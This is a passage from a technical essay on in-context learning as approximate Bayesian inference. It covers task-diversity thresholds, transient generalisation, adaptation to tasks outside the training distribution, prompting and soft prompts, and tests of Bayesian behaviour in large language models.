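A simplified transformer with linear attention has a much lower threshold. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier proof that such a model switches once the number of tasks exceeds the number of dimensions, and finds the same switch when the tasks have more structure. In eight dimensions, the threshold would be eight tasks. The comparison is limited because a linear-attention model can't represent the memorising predictor.

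### Generalising solutions that fade

Below the threshold, a network may generalise for a while and then stop. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports this for a classification task that a network can solve either by copying the label of a matching example in the context or by recalling a label stored in its weights. The network first learned to use the context, but with much longer training it came to rely on its weights, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments had stopped before in-context learning peaked, so it had seemed permanent.

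Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found the same pattern in the regression problem. Their two-layer transformers ended up memorising the tasks when trained on up to 128 of them, and performing ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, the transformers approached ridge regression before they turned to memorising. The threshold is far below $2^{14}$, but their network had fewer layers, their targets had less noise, and the researchers located the threshold by which solution the network had reached at the end of training, not by the effect of extra data.

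*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the contrast in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. When the model trains on 10 tasks in 10 dimensions, its error on new tasks eventually rises, but with 100 tasks the error falls steadily. The training loss falls in both cases.

In-context learning need not fade, however. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that in the classification task, it is replaced by a hybrid strategy that uses both the weights and the context. The two strategies share parts of their circuitry, and the hybrid helps in-context learning form before replacing it. The researchers used this analysis to find a training setup in which in-context learning persists.

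### Simplicity against training loss

Training can find the generalising solution even though memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training weighs solutions as a Bayesian would weigh hypotheses, by their fit to the data and their simplicity. Ridge regression is the simpler solution because it is a short procedure whose length doesn't depend on $M$, whereas memorising requires storing every task.

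They write the log odds of memorising over generalising, after $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, as

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\Delta K(M)^\beta.$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss. $\Delta K^\beta$ is shorthand for the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power $\beta$. The experimenters estimated each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of its code and data. The other three symbols are constants, and $\alpha$ makes the evidence grow more slowly than the number of steps.

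Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term grows and overtakes it when

$$N^*=\left(\frac{\Delta K^\beta}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks delay the switch both by making the memorising predictor more complex and by shrinking its advantage in loss. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would make the switch four times as late. On this account, the task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which $N^*$ exceeds the length of the experiment.

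The formula, with three fitted constants, predicted the networks' outputs well. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, classification and drawing balls from urns, using 72 combinations of conditions with 11 training runs each. In regression it explained 97% of the variation in the outputs on average. I have less confidence in the complexity measure, because the experimenters had to multiply the size of the generalising predictor's code by five to get a good fit in three of the classification conditions. Many networks also stopped short of full memorisation, which the formula doesn't predict, and lowering the learning rate during training only sometimes corrected this.

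Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off from the theory of Bayesian inference over a network's weights. There, a simple solution beats a more accurate one as long as

$$\frac{\ln n}{n}>\frac{\text{difference in loss}}{\text{difference in complexity}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training samples and complexity is roughly the number of parameters that a solution really uses. With a complexity difference of 50 and a loss difference of 0.01, the accurate solution wins after about 55,000 samples. If the loss difference is only 0.001, it takes about 670,000. In their networks, the measured complexity of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where fading began. Above 32 tasks it stopped rising, which may mean that those networks had memorised their tasks only partly.

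Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference over weights, so this is an analogy that happens to fit. It also predicts that networks should always memorise eventually, because $\ln n/n$ goes to zero, but Carroll and colleagues never saw this happen above the threshold. They suggest this could be due to limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn late in training, or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but they leave the question open.

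### The shape of the task set

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same sequence of events without any inference over solutions. They study kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features of its input and never learns new ones. Such a method learns simple polynomials of its input before complicated ones. For the regression problem this produces three phases:

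1. The model learns the average of the training tasks and predicts with that.
2. It learns to multiply each example's input by its target and add up the products, which gives a rough estimate of the current task's weights, whether or not the task is new.
3. It learns higher-degree terms, which pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

The generalising solution is therefore roughly an unfinished version of the memorising one. The terms in the third phase depend on the skewness, kurtosis and higher statistics of the training tasks, which measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. A mean and a covariance fully determine a Gaussian, so if the tasks were truly Gaussian, the network would have nothing more of this kind to learn. A large random sample of tasks is nearly Gaussian, which would explain why task diversity helps.

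In the earlier experiments, the number of tasks and the shape of the task set changed together. Turnbull and Simon separated them. In three dimensions, they chose just four tasks with zero mean and equal variance in every direction. A model with fixed random features generalised almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorised them after a billion samples. They then trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 tasks in eight dimensions, varying the kurtosis of the set. All the networks first approached ridge regression. Networks trained on sets with ordinary kurtosis began to memorise first, and those trained on sets with reduced kurtosis did so later. Networks trained on sets with no kurtosis kept generalising throughout training.

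The compression measure of complexity doesn't easily explain this result. All the sets had 256 tasks, so their lists should compress to similar sizes. If memorising also reduces training loss by similar amounts, the formula for $N^*$ predicts similar switching times. A measure based on the network's parameters might explain the result better, but the experiment didn't include one.

The polynomial account is also incomplete. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the estimate from the second phase recovers only about 64% of the true weights on average. Transformers come closer to ridge regression than this estimate does, so they must compute more than this one term. The theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, but task diversity affects fixed-feature methods in other settings too. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that training on more tasks narrows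 the gap between familiar and new tasks, both for a kernel method and for a model that learns its features. For the kernel method, this comes with lower accuracy on the training tasks.

### Unable to memorise, or not there yet?

If networks above the threshold depart from the Bayesian answer because they have not converged, they should memorise the training tasks given enough time. Wurgaft and colleagues believe they saw this begin in networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks. Throughout training, these networks moved closer to ridge regression, as Raventós and colleagues had reported, but they moved closer to the memorising predictor even faster. Wurgaft and colleagues say this refutes the earlier claim that more training only strengthens generalisation.

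A network can move closer to both predictors at once by reducing errors unrelated to either. That alone wouldn't make it approach the more distant predictor faster than the nearer one, so the shift towards memorising is probably real. It is an extrapolation to say that the shift would continue until the network matched the memorising predictor. The networks also differed from the standard 2023 network, which had a much higher threshold.

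Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find evidence for a hard limit. They train a two-layer transformer on Markov chains, random sequences in which each of ten symbols has its own probabilities for the next symbol. The transformer can either identify which of $K$ training chains it is seeing or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. They traced the circuits behind each strategy and found two thresholds.

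Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms before the generalising one has time to. Between the thresholds, the network generalises first and memorises later. The time it takes to memorise grows roughly as $1/(K_2^*-K)^2$, where $K_2^*$ is the upper threshold, so halving the distance to $K_2^*$ quadruples it. Above $K_2^*$, the network apparently never memorises, however long it trains, because it can't reliably store and retrieve that many chains, so realizability fails.

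The two accounts therefore predict different switching times, which can be measured. The formula for $N^*$ gives a finite switching time for any number of tasks as long as memorising has some advantage in loss, while Gibson and colleagues expect the time to become infinite at a particular number of tasks. The predictions are hard to tell apart because both rise steeply, and experiments near the threshold take the most compute. A test that needs less compute would be to train a copy of the network on the memorising predictor's outputs. If the copy matches them, the architecture has enough capacity and ordinary training failed to find the solution. If it doesn't, capacity is the more likely obstacle, though the copy's training might also have failed.

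### Which prior did the network learn?

Ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian prior, so one can also describe the network above the threshold as Bayesian with a smoother prior than its training tasks justify. Wurgaft and colleagues favour a version of this view, arguing that the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian, and that a preference for simple solutions is one of them.

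Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network's prior is a blurred copy of the training set, the obvious candidate for a smoother prior. They replaced each training task with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. With $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, the transformer did better on new tasks than this blurred predictor. This rules out priors made of round clouds of equal width around the training tasks, but not a single broad Gaussian.

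A network might have learned the distribution the tasks were drawn from, or only a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. With thousands of Gaussian tasks, these two priors are nearly the same. Raventós and colleagues also drew weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and again found a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above that threshold, more data improved performance on new Laplace tasks. Comparing these networks with both ridge regression and the Laplace optimum would show whether they had learned more than the mean and covariance.

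In the kurtosis experiment, the prior that best described a network changed during training. A Gaussian described all three groups at first, but later described only the group without kurtosis. Any claim about a network's learned prior therefore has to specify the stage of training.

### Can "Bayesian for some prior" be refuted?

If we don't restrict what counts as a task, a network can't depart from the Bayesian answer, because any predictor that assigns probabilities to sequences is Bayesian for a prior containing a single task, the predictor's own distribution. The claim that a network departs from the Bayesian answer becomes testable once we fix what counts as a task.

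Suppose that tasks must be linear functions with Gaussian noise of known variance, and that the inputs carry no information about the task. For any prior $p(w)$, the posterior is then

$$p(w\mid X,y)\propto p(w)\exp\Bigl(\frac{w\cdot X^\top y}{\sigma^2}-\frac{w^\top X^\top X\,w}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr).$$

Whatever the prior, the forecast must be a linear function of the new input, and it can't depend on the order of the examples. Differentiating the posterior mean $\hat w$ gives a further condition:

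$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial (X^\top y)}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w\mid X,y)}{\sigma^2}.$$

A covariance matrix never gives a negative variance in any direction, so if we raise the target of one example and change nothing else, the forecast for that example's input must not fall. A network that clearly violated any of these conditions would not be Bayesian for any prior over linear tasks. Small violations would mean little, because trained networks are only approximate. Passing the tests wouldn't identify the prior.

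The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues can be tested in a similar way. It averages the memorising and generalising forecasts with weights that are set by training and stay fixed throughout a sequence. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would also update the weights during the sequence. Suppose the memorising predictor allows only 0.2 or 0.8 as a coin's probability of heads, while the generalising one uses Laplace's rule. After 30 heads in 50 flips, they forecast heads with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.60, and the fixed average with equal weights is 0.70. But this result fits neither 0.2 nor 0.8 well, so a Bayesian who began with equal weights would put over 98% on the generalising predictor and forecast 0.60.

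Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training tasks and named new tasks as a next step. The two kinds of averaging differ most clearly on new tasks, because there the context is evidence that none of the memorised tasks is the right one.

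## Can a Bayes-optimal network adapt to tasks outside its training distribution?

A network that exactly matched the Bayes-optimal predictor could not learn a task that its training distribution rules out. With enough data, it would usually converge to the closest task in that distribution. Real networks only approximate this predictor, and some learn tasks that exact inference would miss. Prompting has a similar limit, because a Bayesian predictor treats a prompt as more data.

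### When the true task is missing

Under Bayes' rule, a prior probability of zero stays at zero, so context can only shift weight among the tasks that the prior contains.

Suppose a predictor's prior contains two equally likely coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.7, and the predictor then sees flips of a coin with bias 0.6. Its forecast is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.7, so it may pass through 0.6, but it ends up at 0.7. The KL divergence from the true coin is 0.023 nats for the 0.7 coin and 0.382 nats for the 0.2 coin, so more flips make the predictor more confident in the wrong coin. Over 1,000 flips, its total log loss is about 23 nats higher than that of a predictor that knows the bias. For Laplace's rule, whose prior includes 0.6, the excess is less than 3 nats.

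*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a general version of this result. If the prior excludes the true distribution and some technical conditions hold, the posterior concentrates near the included distributions with the smallest KL divergence from the true one. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual condition on the prior isn't enough.

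If two tasks in the training distribution are equally close to the true task, the posterior may never settle on either. For example, a fair coin is equally far from coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and each flip changes the odds between them by a factor of four. After 100 fair flips, there is a 92% chance that the predictor assigns at least 94% probability to one of the two coins, although neither has the correct bias.

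With enough data, a Bayes-optimal predictor can identify a task that was very rare in training, but not one that was missing. If the first predictor's prior had also included the 0.6 coin, with a millionth of the weight of the 0.7 coin, the two would become about equally probable after about 610 flips of the 0.6 coin. The bound for shifted task distributions in the sixth section likewise covers only tasks that had some weight in training.

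"Closest" refers to everything the predictor receives, features as well as labels. Kobialka and colleagues show that when the prior excludes the true process, a prior-data fitted network can therefore favour a hypothesis that fits a dataset's features better but its labels worse, even though the user wants to predict the labels. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* treats the error from tasks that differ from the prior as separate from the two sources of error in the sixth section, limited context and imperfect approximation.

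### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues (2025) treat prompting as conditioning. A prompt is a sequence placed before the data, and a Bayesian predictor updates on it as it would on any other observations. If the observations are independent once the task is known, the prompt's only effect is to replace the prior with a posterior. Genewein and colleagues call a prompt optimal if it makes the predictor nearly Bayes-optimal for the target, which may be one task or a new distribution over tasks.

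If the target is a single task that the training distribution includes, a long enough prompt can make the posterior concentrate on it. For example, if the coin biases used in training were drawn from a uniform distribution, a bias that was never sampled still counts as included. An optimal prompt may not exist if the target is a mixture of tasks, or a task that requires behaviour unlike that of any task in the prior.

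The best prompt doesn't have to look like data from the target task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show this in *Why Is Prompting Hard?* with a predictor whose prior covers two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.7. The best prompt of any given length for making the predictor forecast the 0.7 coin consists only of heads. Five heads raise the probability of the 0.7 coin to 99.8%, slightly higher than a representative sample of seven heads and three tails would.

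For the missing 0.6 coin, the best prompt depends on how many flips the predictor has to forecast. For a single flip, five heads and five tails work well because they bring the forecast to 0.598, while six heads and four tails bring it to 0.687. For long sequences, the best prompt is again all heads. If the prompt left substantial weight on both coins, new flips would soon shift that weight, so the predictor does better when the prompt puts nearly all of it on the 0.7 coin from the start.

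Wenliang and colleagues found a similar result with bandits. They trained networks on records of players whose skill ranged from random choice to Thompson sampling, then prompted them with eight pulls and their rewards. The payout probabilities changed after the prompt, so the prompt was informative only about the player's skill. The best prompts, found by exhaustive search, showed little exploration and mostly exploited the better lever. They led to higher returns than prompts recorded from Thompson sampling.

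### Why no prompt turns a uniform prior into two coins

Suppose a predictor trained on coins with uniformly random biases has to adapt to an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Its prior includes both biases, but an ideal prompt would have to produce a posterior with two separate peaks. No prompt can do this, because after $h$ heads in $n$ flips the posterior is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$, which never has more than one peak. The posterior's variance is at most $1/(4n)$, so longer prompts make it narrower.

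The table compares forecasts of heads from the second section's two-coin predictor and from the uniform-prior predictor with different prompts.

| Predictor | No flips | 1 head | 16 heads in 20 flips | 4 heads in 20 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Uniform prior, no prompt | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.773 | 0.227 |
| Uniform prior, prompt of 3 heads and 3 tails | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
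| Uniform prior, prompt of 5 heads and 1 tail | 0.750 | 0.778 | 0.786 | 0.357 |

The balanced prompt only slows adaptation, because it adds evidence that the coin is close to fair. The lopsided prompt helps with one coin but hurts with the other.

This limit depends on the prior. If the prior consists of two coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with as many heads as tails leaves both equally likely. An unusual prompt can also make a predictor less certain. If the prior gives 99% probability to a fair coin and 1% to one that always lands tails, seven tails in a row make the two almost equally likely.

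Genewein and colleagues also construct predictors that can be prompted to match any mixture from a chosen class. In one construction, the prompt is a program that computes the desired prior. In another, the training sources draw a new sequence from the same mixture at growing intervals, so the predictor can learn the mixture itself from a long enough prompt of such sequences. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, from the fifth section, can learn every computable distribution in this second way, but the prompts may have to be very long. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open question.

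### Adapting trained networks to one coin or two

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on an LSTM and a transformer, each with a single main layer of width 128. They trained both networks on sequences of 100 coin flips with uniformly random biases, then adapted them either to one coin with bias 0.2 or to the equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. Each adaptation used 256,000 sequences of 50 flips, and they repeated it ten times. They then measured regret over 200 flips.

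They compared three ways to adapt the networks:

- **Ordinary tokens.** They tried all 64 prompts of six flips and kept the best.
- **Free vectors.** In *soft prompting*, gradient descent chooses six vectors of 128 numbers, which enter the network in place of encoded flips. The weights stay fixed. (Two more restricted versions tuned only two numbers per position.)
- **Weight tuning.** Gradient descent changes all the weights, only those of the input or output layers, or a small add-on to the transformer's attention weights called LoRA.

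The LSTM and the transformer gave similar results:

| What changed | One coin, 0.2 | Two coins, 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary tokens | Not optimal | Not optimal |
| Six free vectors | Optimal | Better than no tuning, but not optimal |
| Weights | Very good with most methods | Optimal with full tuning; also with LoRA on the transformer |

The ordinary tokens did not produce the right forecasts for the single coin because six flips contain too little evidence. After one head and five tails, the Bayesian forecast is 0.25, and another head raises it to 0.33, while the right forecast stays at 0.2. The optimality result for single tasks guarantees success only if the prompt is long enough.

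Lengthening the free-vector prompts from six positions to 25 helped marginally at best on two coins, so prompt length doesn't explain the failure there. Weight tuning can succeed because it changes how the network updates on each flip, but it overwrites the original predictor, which is lost unless someone keeps a copy of the old weights.

### Why free vectors can do more than any six flips

After six coin flips, a predictor that counts heads and tails can have only seven different pairs of counts. Free vectors can put a network into states that no sequence of six flips produces. In the trained networks, one main direction of the internal state tracked the number of flips and another tracked the ratio of heads to tails. The free vectors moved the transformer's state well outside its normal range, but its later updates remained stable.

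Suppose, as a simplification, that free vectors could set the two counts to any positive numbers. Setting them to 200 heads and 800 tails would keep the forecast close to 0.2 for a long time, as the single coin requires. No pair of counts suits the two-coin mixture. Matching the mixture's forecast of 0.68 after one head would take about 0.89 imaginary heads and as many imaginary tails, but those counts would give a forecast of 0.776 instead of 0.800 after 16 heads in 20 flips.

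Bayesian theory doesn't cover such prompts, because a free vector isn't a possible observation and has no probability under any task. Their failure on two coins is therefore an experimental result, not a prediction of the theory, although it matches the limit for ordinary prompts.

Free vectors must do more than set counts, because they also work on a transformer with random weights, which hasn't learned to count. With six free vectors, an untrained transformer predicted nearly optimally, both for uniformly random biases and for the two-coin mixture, but its predictions quickly got worse after the 50 flips used in tuning. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM. So success with free vectors is poor evidence that a network already had the target task among its hypotheses.

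Free vectors have limits in other settings too. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights can't learn some datasets, however many free vectors one adds. The general condition, which *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes informally, is that the new task must be similar enough to the pretraining tasks that the weights already contain the circuits it requires.

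### Networks that go beyond their prior

Trained networks sometimes do better on tasks missing from their training than exact Bayesian inference would. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this on linear functions of ten inputs in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* Each task was a direction on a sphere, and the training tasks came only from a cap, meaning all directions within a certain angle of its centre. A 90° cap covers half the sphere, and a 180° cap covers all of it.

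Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. With noisy targets, the threshold was about 135°.

An exact Bayesian estimator can't do this. Its estimate is an average of directions in the cap, and such an average never equals a direction outside it. With a cap of 135°, the nearest training task to one at 175° is 40° away, so even with unlimited noisy examples, the estimator's squared error would stay about 0.47 above the noise. Goddard and colleagues conclude that the transformers outperform the Bayesian estimator on tasks missing from training because they fail to match its solution. The previous section described a similar departure from the Bayesian solution, but there the new regression tasks came from the same distribution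 as the training tasks.

It isn't clear why the threshold is near 120°. The angle stayed about the same with three inputs and with networks of two, three or ten layers. A cap of 120° leaves out a quarter of the sphere in three dimensions but only about 6% in ten, so the size of the missing region doesn't explain the threshold. Goddard and colleagues do not determine which prior would produce the transformers' behaviour.

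The directions that the training tasks cover also matter. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) study a model with one layer of linear attention. Suppose that the target depends only on the first input in some training tasks, and only on the second in the others. A Bayesian with this prior would assign zero probability to a task that uses both. The linear model can learn such a task because its limited capacity prevents it from representing the either-or rule, so it in effect treats the training tasks as one broad Gaussian.

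The same model fails on a third input that no training task used. If the training tasks span $q$ directions and the new tasks are tilted out of that span by an angle $\theta$, the squared error with unlimited examples is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. At 30°, the model permanently misses a quarter of the signal. A small GPT-2 transformer showed the same pattern in experiments. Kwon and colleagues see this as a fundamental limit of in-context learning. But staying within the span isn't enough for every network, since even a narrow cap spans all ten directions, and Goddard and colleagues' transformers still failed outside it.

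Other networks behave more like the Bayesian learner that settles for the closest training task. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-2 model examples of a type of mathematical function it hadn't trained on. Its predictions resembled those of a learner that picks a type of function from training, preferring one with low error on the new task, and fits it to the examples.

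*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* finds that greater variety in the training tasks can improve or worsen results on new tasks, depending on how well the structure of the training tasks matches that of the new ones.

More training data can also hurt adaptation to new tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, replace coins with loaded dice. Each of $D$ dice has $K$ faces with randomly chosen probabilities, and each training sequence consists of $T$ rolls of one die. The optimal forecast for a new die is the many-sided version of Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary roll of each face to the observed counts, but for the training dice it is better to work out which one is being rolled.

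A transformer trained on only 32 dice, each with 64 faces, matched the optimal predictor for those dice. On new dice, it did worse than assigning every face equal probability. When trained on 8,192 dice instead, it followed the add-one rule on both the training dice and new ones.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculate that learning the dice takes about $DK/T$ training sequences, because there are roughly $DK$ probabilities to estimate. With 8,192 dice, 64 faces and 128 rolls per sequence, that is about 4,000 sequences. The data needed for the add-one rule doesn't depend on the number of dice, so a network trained on many dice learns that rule first. In their experiments, performance on new dice began to worsen at about the predicted scale, as the transformers specialised in the training dice. They expect this to happen to any network as its training data grow, unless limits on its size or training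 prevent it from specialising.

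## Does this explain in-context learning in large language models?

Approximate Bayesian inference explains part of in-context learning. Language models learn to predict text from many different sources, so by the argument in the second section, inferring the source from the context should lower their training loss. But in tests with coin flips, models usually shift their forecasts in the right direction and often by the wrong amount. Their forecasts can also depend on the order of examples even when the order carries no information. These failures rule out exact Bayesian inference about coins, but they are weaker evidence against Bayesian inference about text, because nobody can write down the distribution that the models trained on.

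### From designed tasks to documents

A language model trains with the same log loss as the coin predictor, on documents split into tokens (words or parts of words). Each document has hidden properties, such as its subject, format and style, that persist from one sentence to the next, although no program draws a task before each document. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes a prominent theory that treats these properties as the hidden task. On this view, the best forecast of the next token is the posterior predictive from the second section, with these properties in place of the coin's bias.

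This alone explains little, because we can divide the distribution of text into sources in many ways, or not at all. The explanation needs two further claims that could be wrong. One is that training on real documents produces a model that infers such properties. The other is that a prompt made of examples triggers the same inference, even though few documents look like such a prompt.

### Prompts as unlikely documents

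Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out when the second claim holds. They assume that each document has a hidden concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model (see the fourth section). For example, the concept behind short biographies makes a nationality likely to follow a name and an occupation likely to follow a nationality.

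A prompt might list Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then give Marie Curie's name and leave her nationality blank. Biographies rarely jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, so the prompt is improbable under the training distribution. These jumps could mislead a Bayesian learner about the concept the examples share.

Xie and colleagues compare the evidence within each example to the possible damage at the joins. Let $\theta^*$ be the right concept, $\theta$ a wrong one, and $k$ the number of tokens in an example. Their condition is

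$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}\quad\text{for every wrong }\theta.$$

Each term on the left is the average evidence that one token provides against the wrong concept. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the start of an example and from the separator before it. If the condition holds, the posterior concentrates on $\theta^*$ as the number of examples grows, and the most probable answer becomes the correct one.

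Suppose each example provides 1.5 nats of evidence for the right concept and the joins between examples remove at most 1 nat each, leaving at least 0.5 nats per example. After twenty examples, the evidence then typically favours the right concept by a factor of at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Doubling the length of the examples would raise the minimum net evidence to 2 nats per example, if the added tokens were equally informative.

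The theorem assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that this distribution includes the right concept. It also covers only the most probable answer, so a model could behave as the theorem predicts and still give poor probabilities.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens in all, from five concepts. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these documents became more accurate as the number or length of examples in the prompt increased. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or had random transitions. It also failed on five new concepts, as expected from the limit in the previous section.

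The table shows results for prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each, from a version with a vocabulary of 50 tokens.

| Network | Loss on new documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 96% |

The difference between the two larger transformers is within the margin of error, but the LSTM's lead exceeds it, even though its loss was slightly higher than theirs. Average loss is a poor measure of performance on prompts because prompts are rare in training. The sixth section describes the same problem with rare tasks.

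Changing the order of four examples also changed the smallest transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Some dependence on order is correct here, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. The experiment doesn't separate this correct dependence from errors in the network's inference.

### Meta-learning from a single stream

Xie and colleagues designed their set of concepts, but Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can also arise when all the data come from one source and nobody has defined any tasks. They call this *spontaneous meta-learning*.

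The argument assumes that the network's memory has finitely many states. If the data never end, the network must return to at least one of those states over and over. Each return works like the memory reset in the training loop, because the memory is the same whatever data came before. The data between two returns form one training sequence, and the state of the data source at the start of that sequence acts as the task.

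For example, suppose a source repeats the digits 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, and the network's memory clears after every three digits. The network then receives the sequences 001, 100, 110 and 011 equally often, so this single source produces four tasks. The network can't predict the first two digits better than chance, but they show where in the pattern the sequence began, so it can predict the third with certainty.

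The guarantee that a network will return to the same memory state may not matter in practice. A memory of only 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ states, so a network could process any realistic amount of data without repeating one. The argument that relies on these returns is less necessary for language models, because their limited context length already splits the text into separate sequences.

A designer who writes the task distribution chooses the prior that the network should learn. In spontaneous meta-learning, the prior depends on regularities in the data and on when the network's memory happens to repeat, so the designer can't easily control what the network learns. Ortega and colleagues warn that this could lead to undesirable emergent properties and describe it as an open problem in AI safety.

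### A test that doesn't require the prior

Researchers can't calculate the exact Bayesian forecast for a language model without knowing its prior. They can, however, test a property that holds for every prior over coins. Coin flips are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. For exchangeable data, a Bayesian's forecast for the next observation is the same as her forecast for any later one:

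$$P(x_{n+1}=z\mid x_{1:n})=P(x_{n+k}=z\mid x_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k\ge1.$$

The right side averages over everything that could happen in between. If she draws imaginary flips from her own forecasts and updates on them, her forecast may rise or fall, but on average it stays the same, which is called the *martingale property*.

Take Laplace's rule after seven heads in ten flips, when the forecast of heads is 2/3. An imaginary head raises it to 9/13 and an imaginary tail lowers it to 8/13. The head is twice as likely, so the average is

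$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac9{13}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac8{13}=\tfrac23.$$

A predictor that always gives 90% probability to the opposite of the last flip fails the test. After a head, it gives heads a probability of 10% on the next flip and 82% on the one after.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this test to Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. They show why the test matters with the example of a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model fills in the missing results and its average prediction changes, the change can't reflect new evidence, because the model received none. They call this an "introspective hallucination".

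In the coin experiment, the models received 50 flips and generated either 25 or 100 more. The experimenters compared these continuations with those of an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior. When generating 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, and GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more common when the models generated 100.

The other experiments gave stronger evidence of violations, even with short continuations. After 100 normally distributed numbers with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and GPT-3.5 did so under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on patient records written in words, where each record gave one symptom and one diagnosis.

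Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank as they received more flips. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Long continuations are a hard test because small errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of slipping into some other kind of text at each flip, 22% of the 25-flip continuations and 63% of the 100-flip ones would contain a slip. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that Bayesian behaviour in language models is only approximate during long generation.

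### Coin flips with a changing bias

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They measured the probabilities that openly available models gave to "heads" and "tails" in 50 differently worded prompts. When the prompt contained no flips, every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) mostly gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias.

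Example flips had more effect. Three markedly improved Llama 3.1's forecasts, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's bias. Model size made little difference in the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model was often worse than the smaller ones.

In the next experiment, the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. Ordinary counting didn't match the models' forecasts, but discounted counting often did. Discounted counting multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before adding each new flip. The total count then approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which the table gives in brackets as the model's effective memory in flips.

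| Model | $\gamma$ before instruction tuning | $\gamma$ after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |

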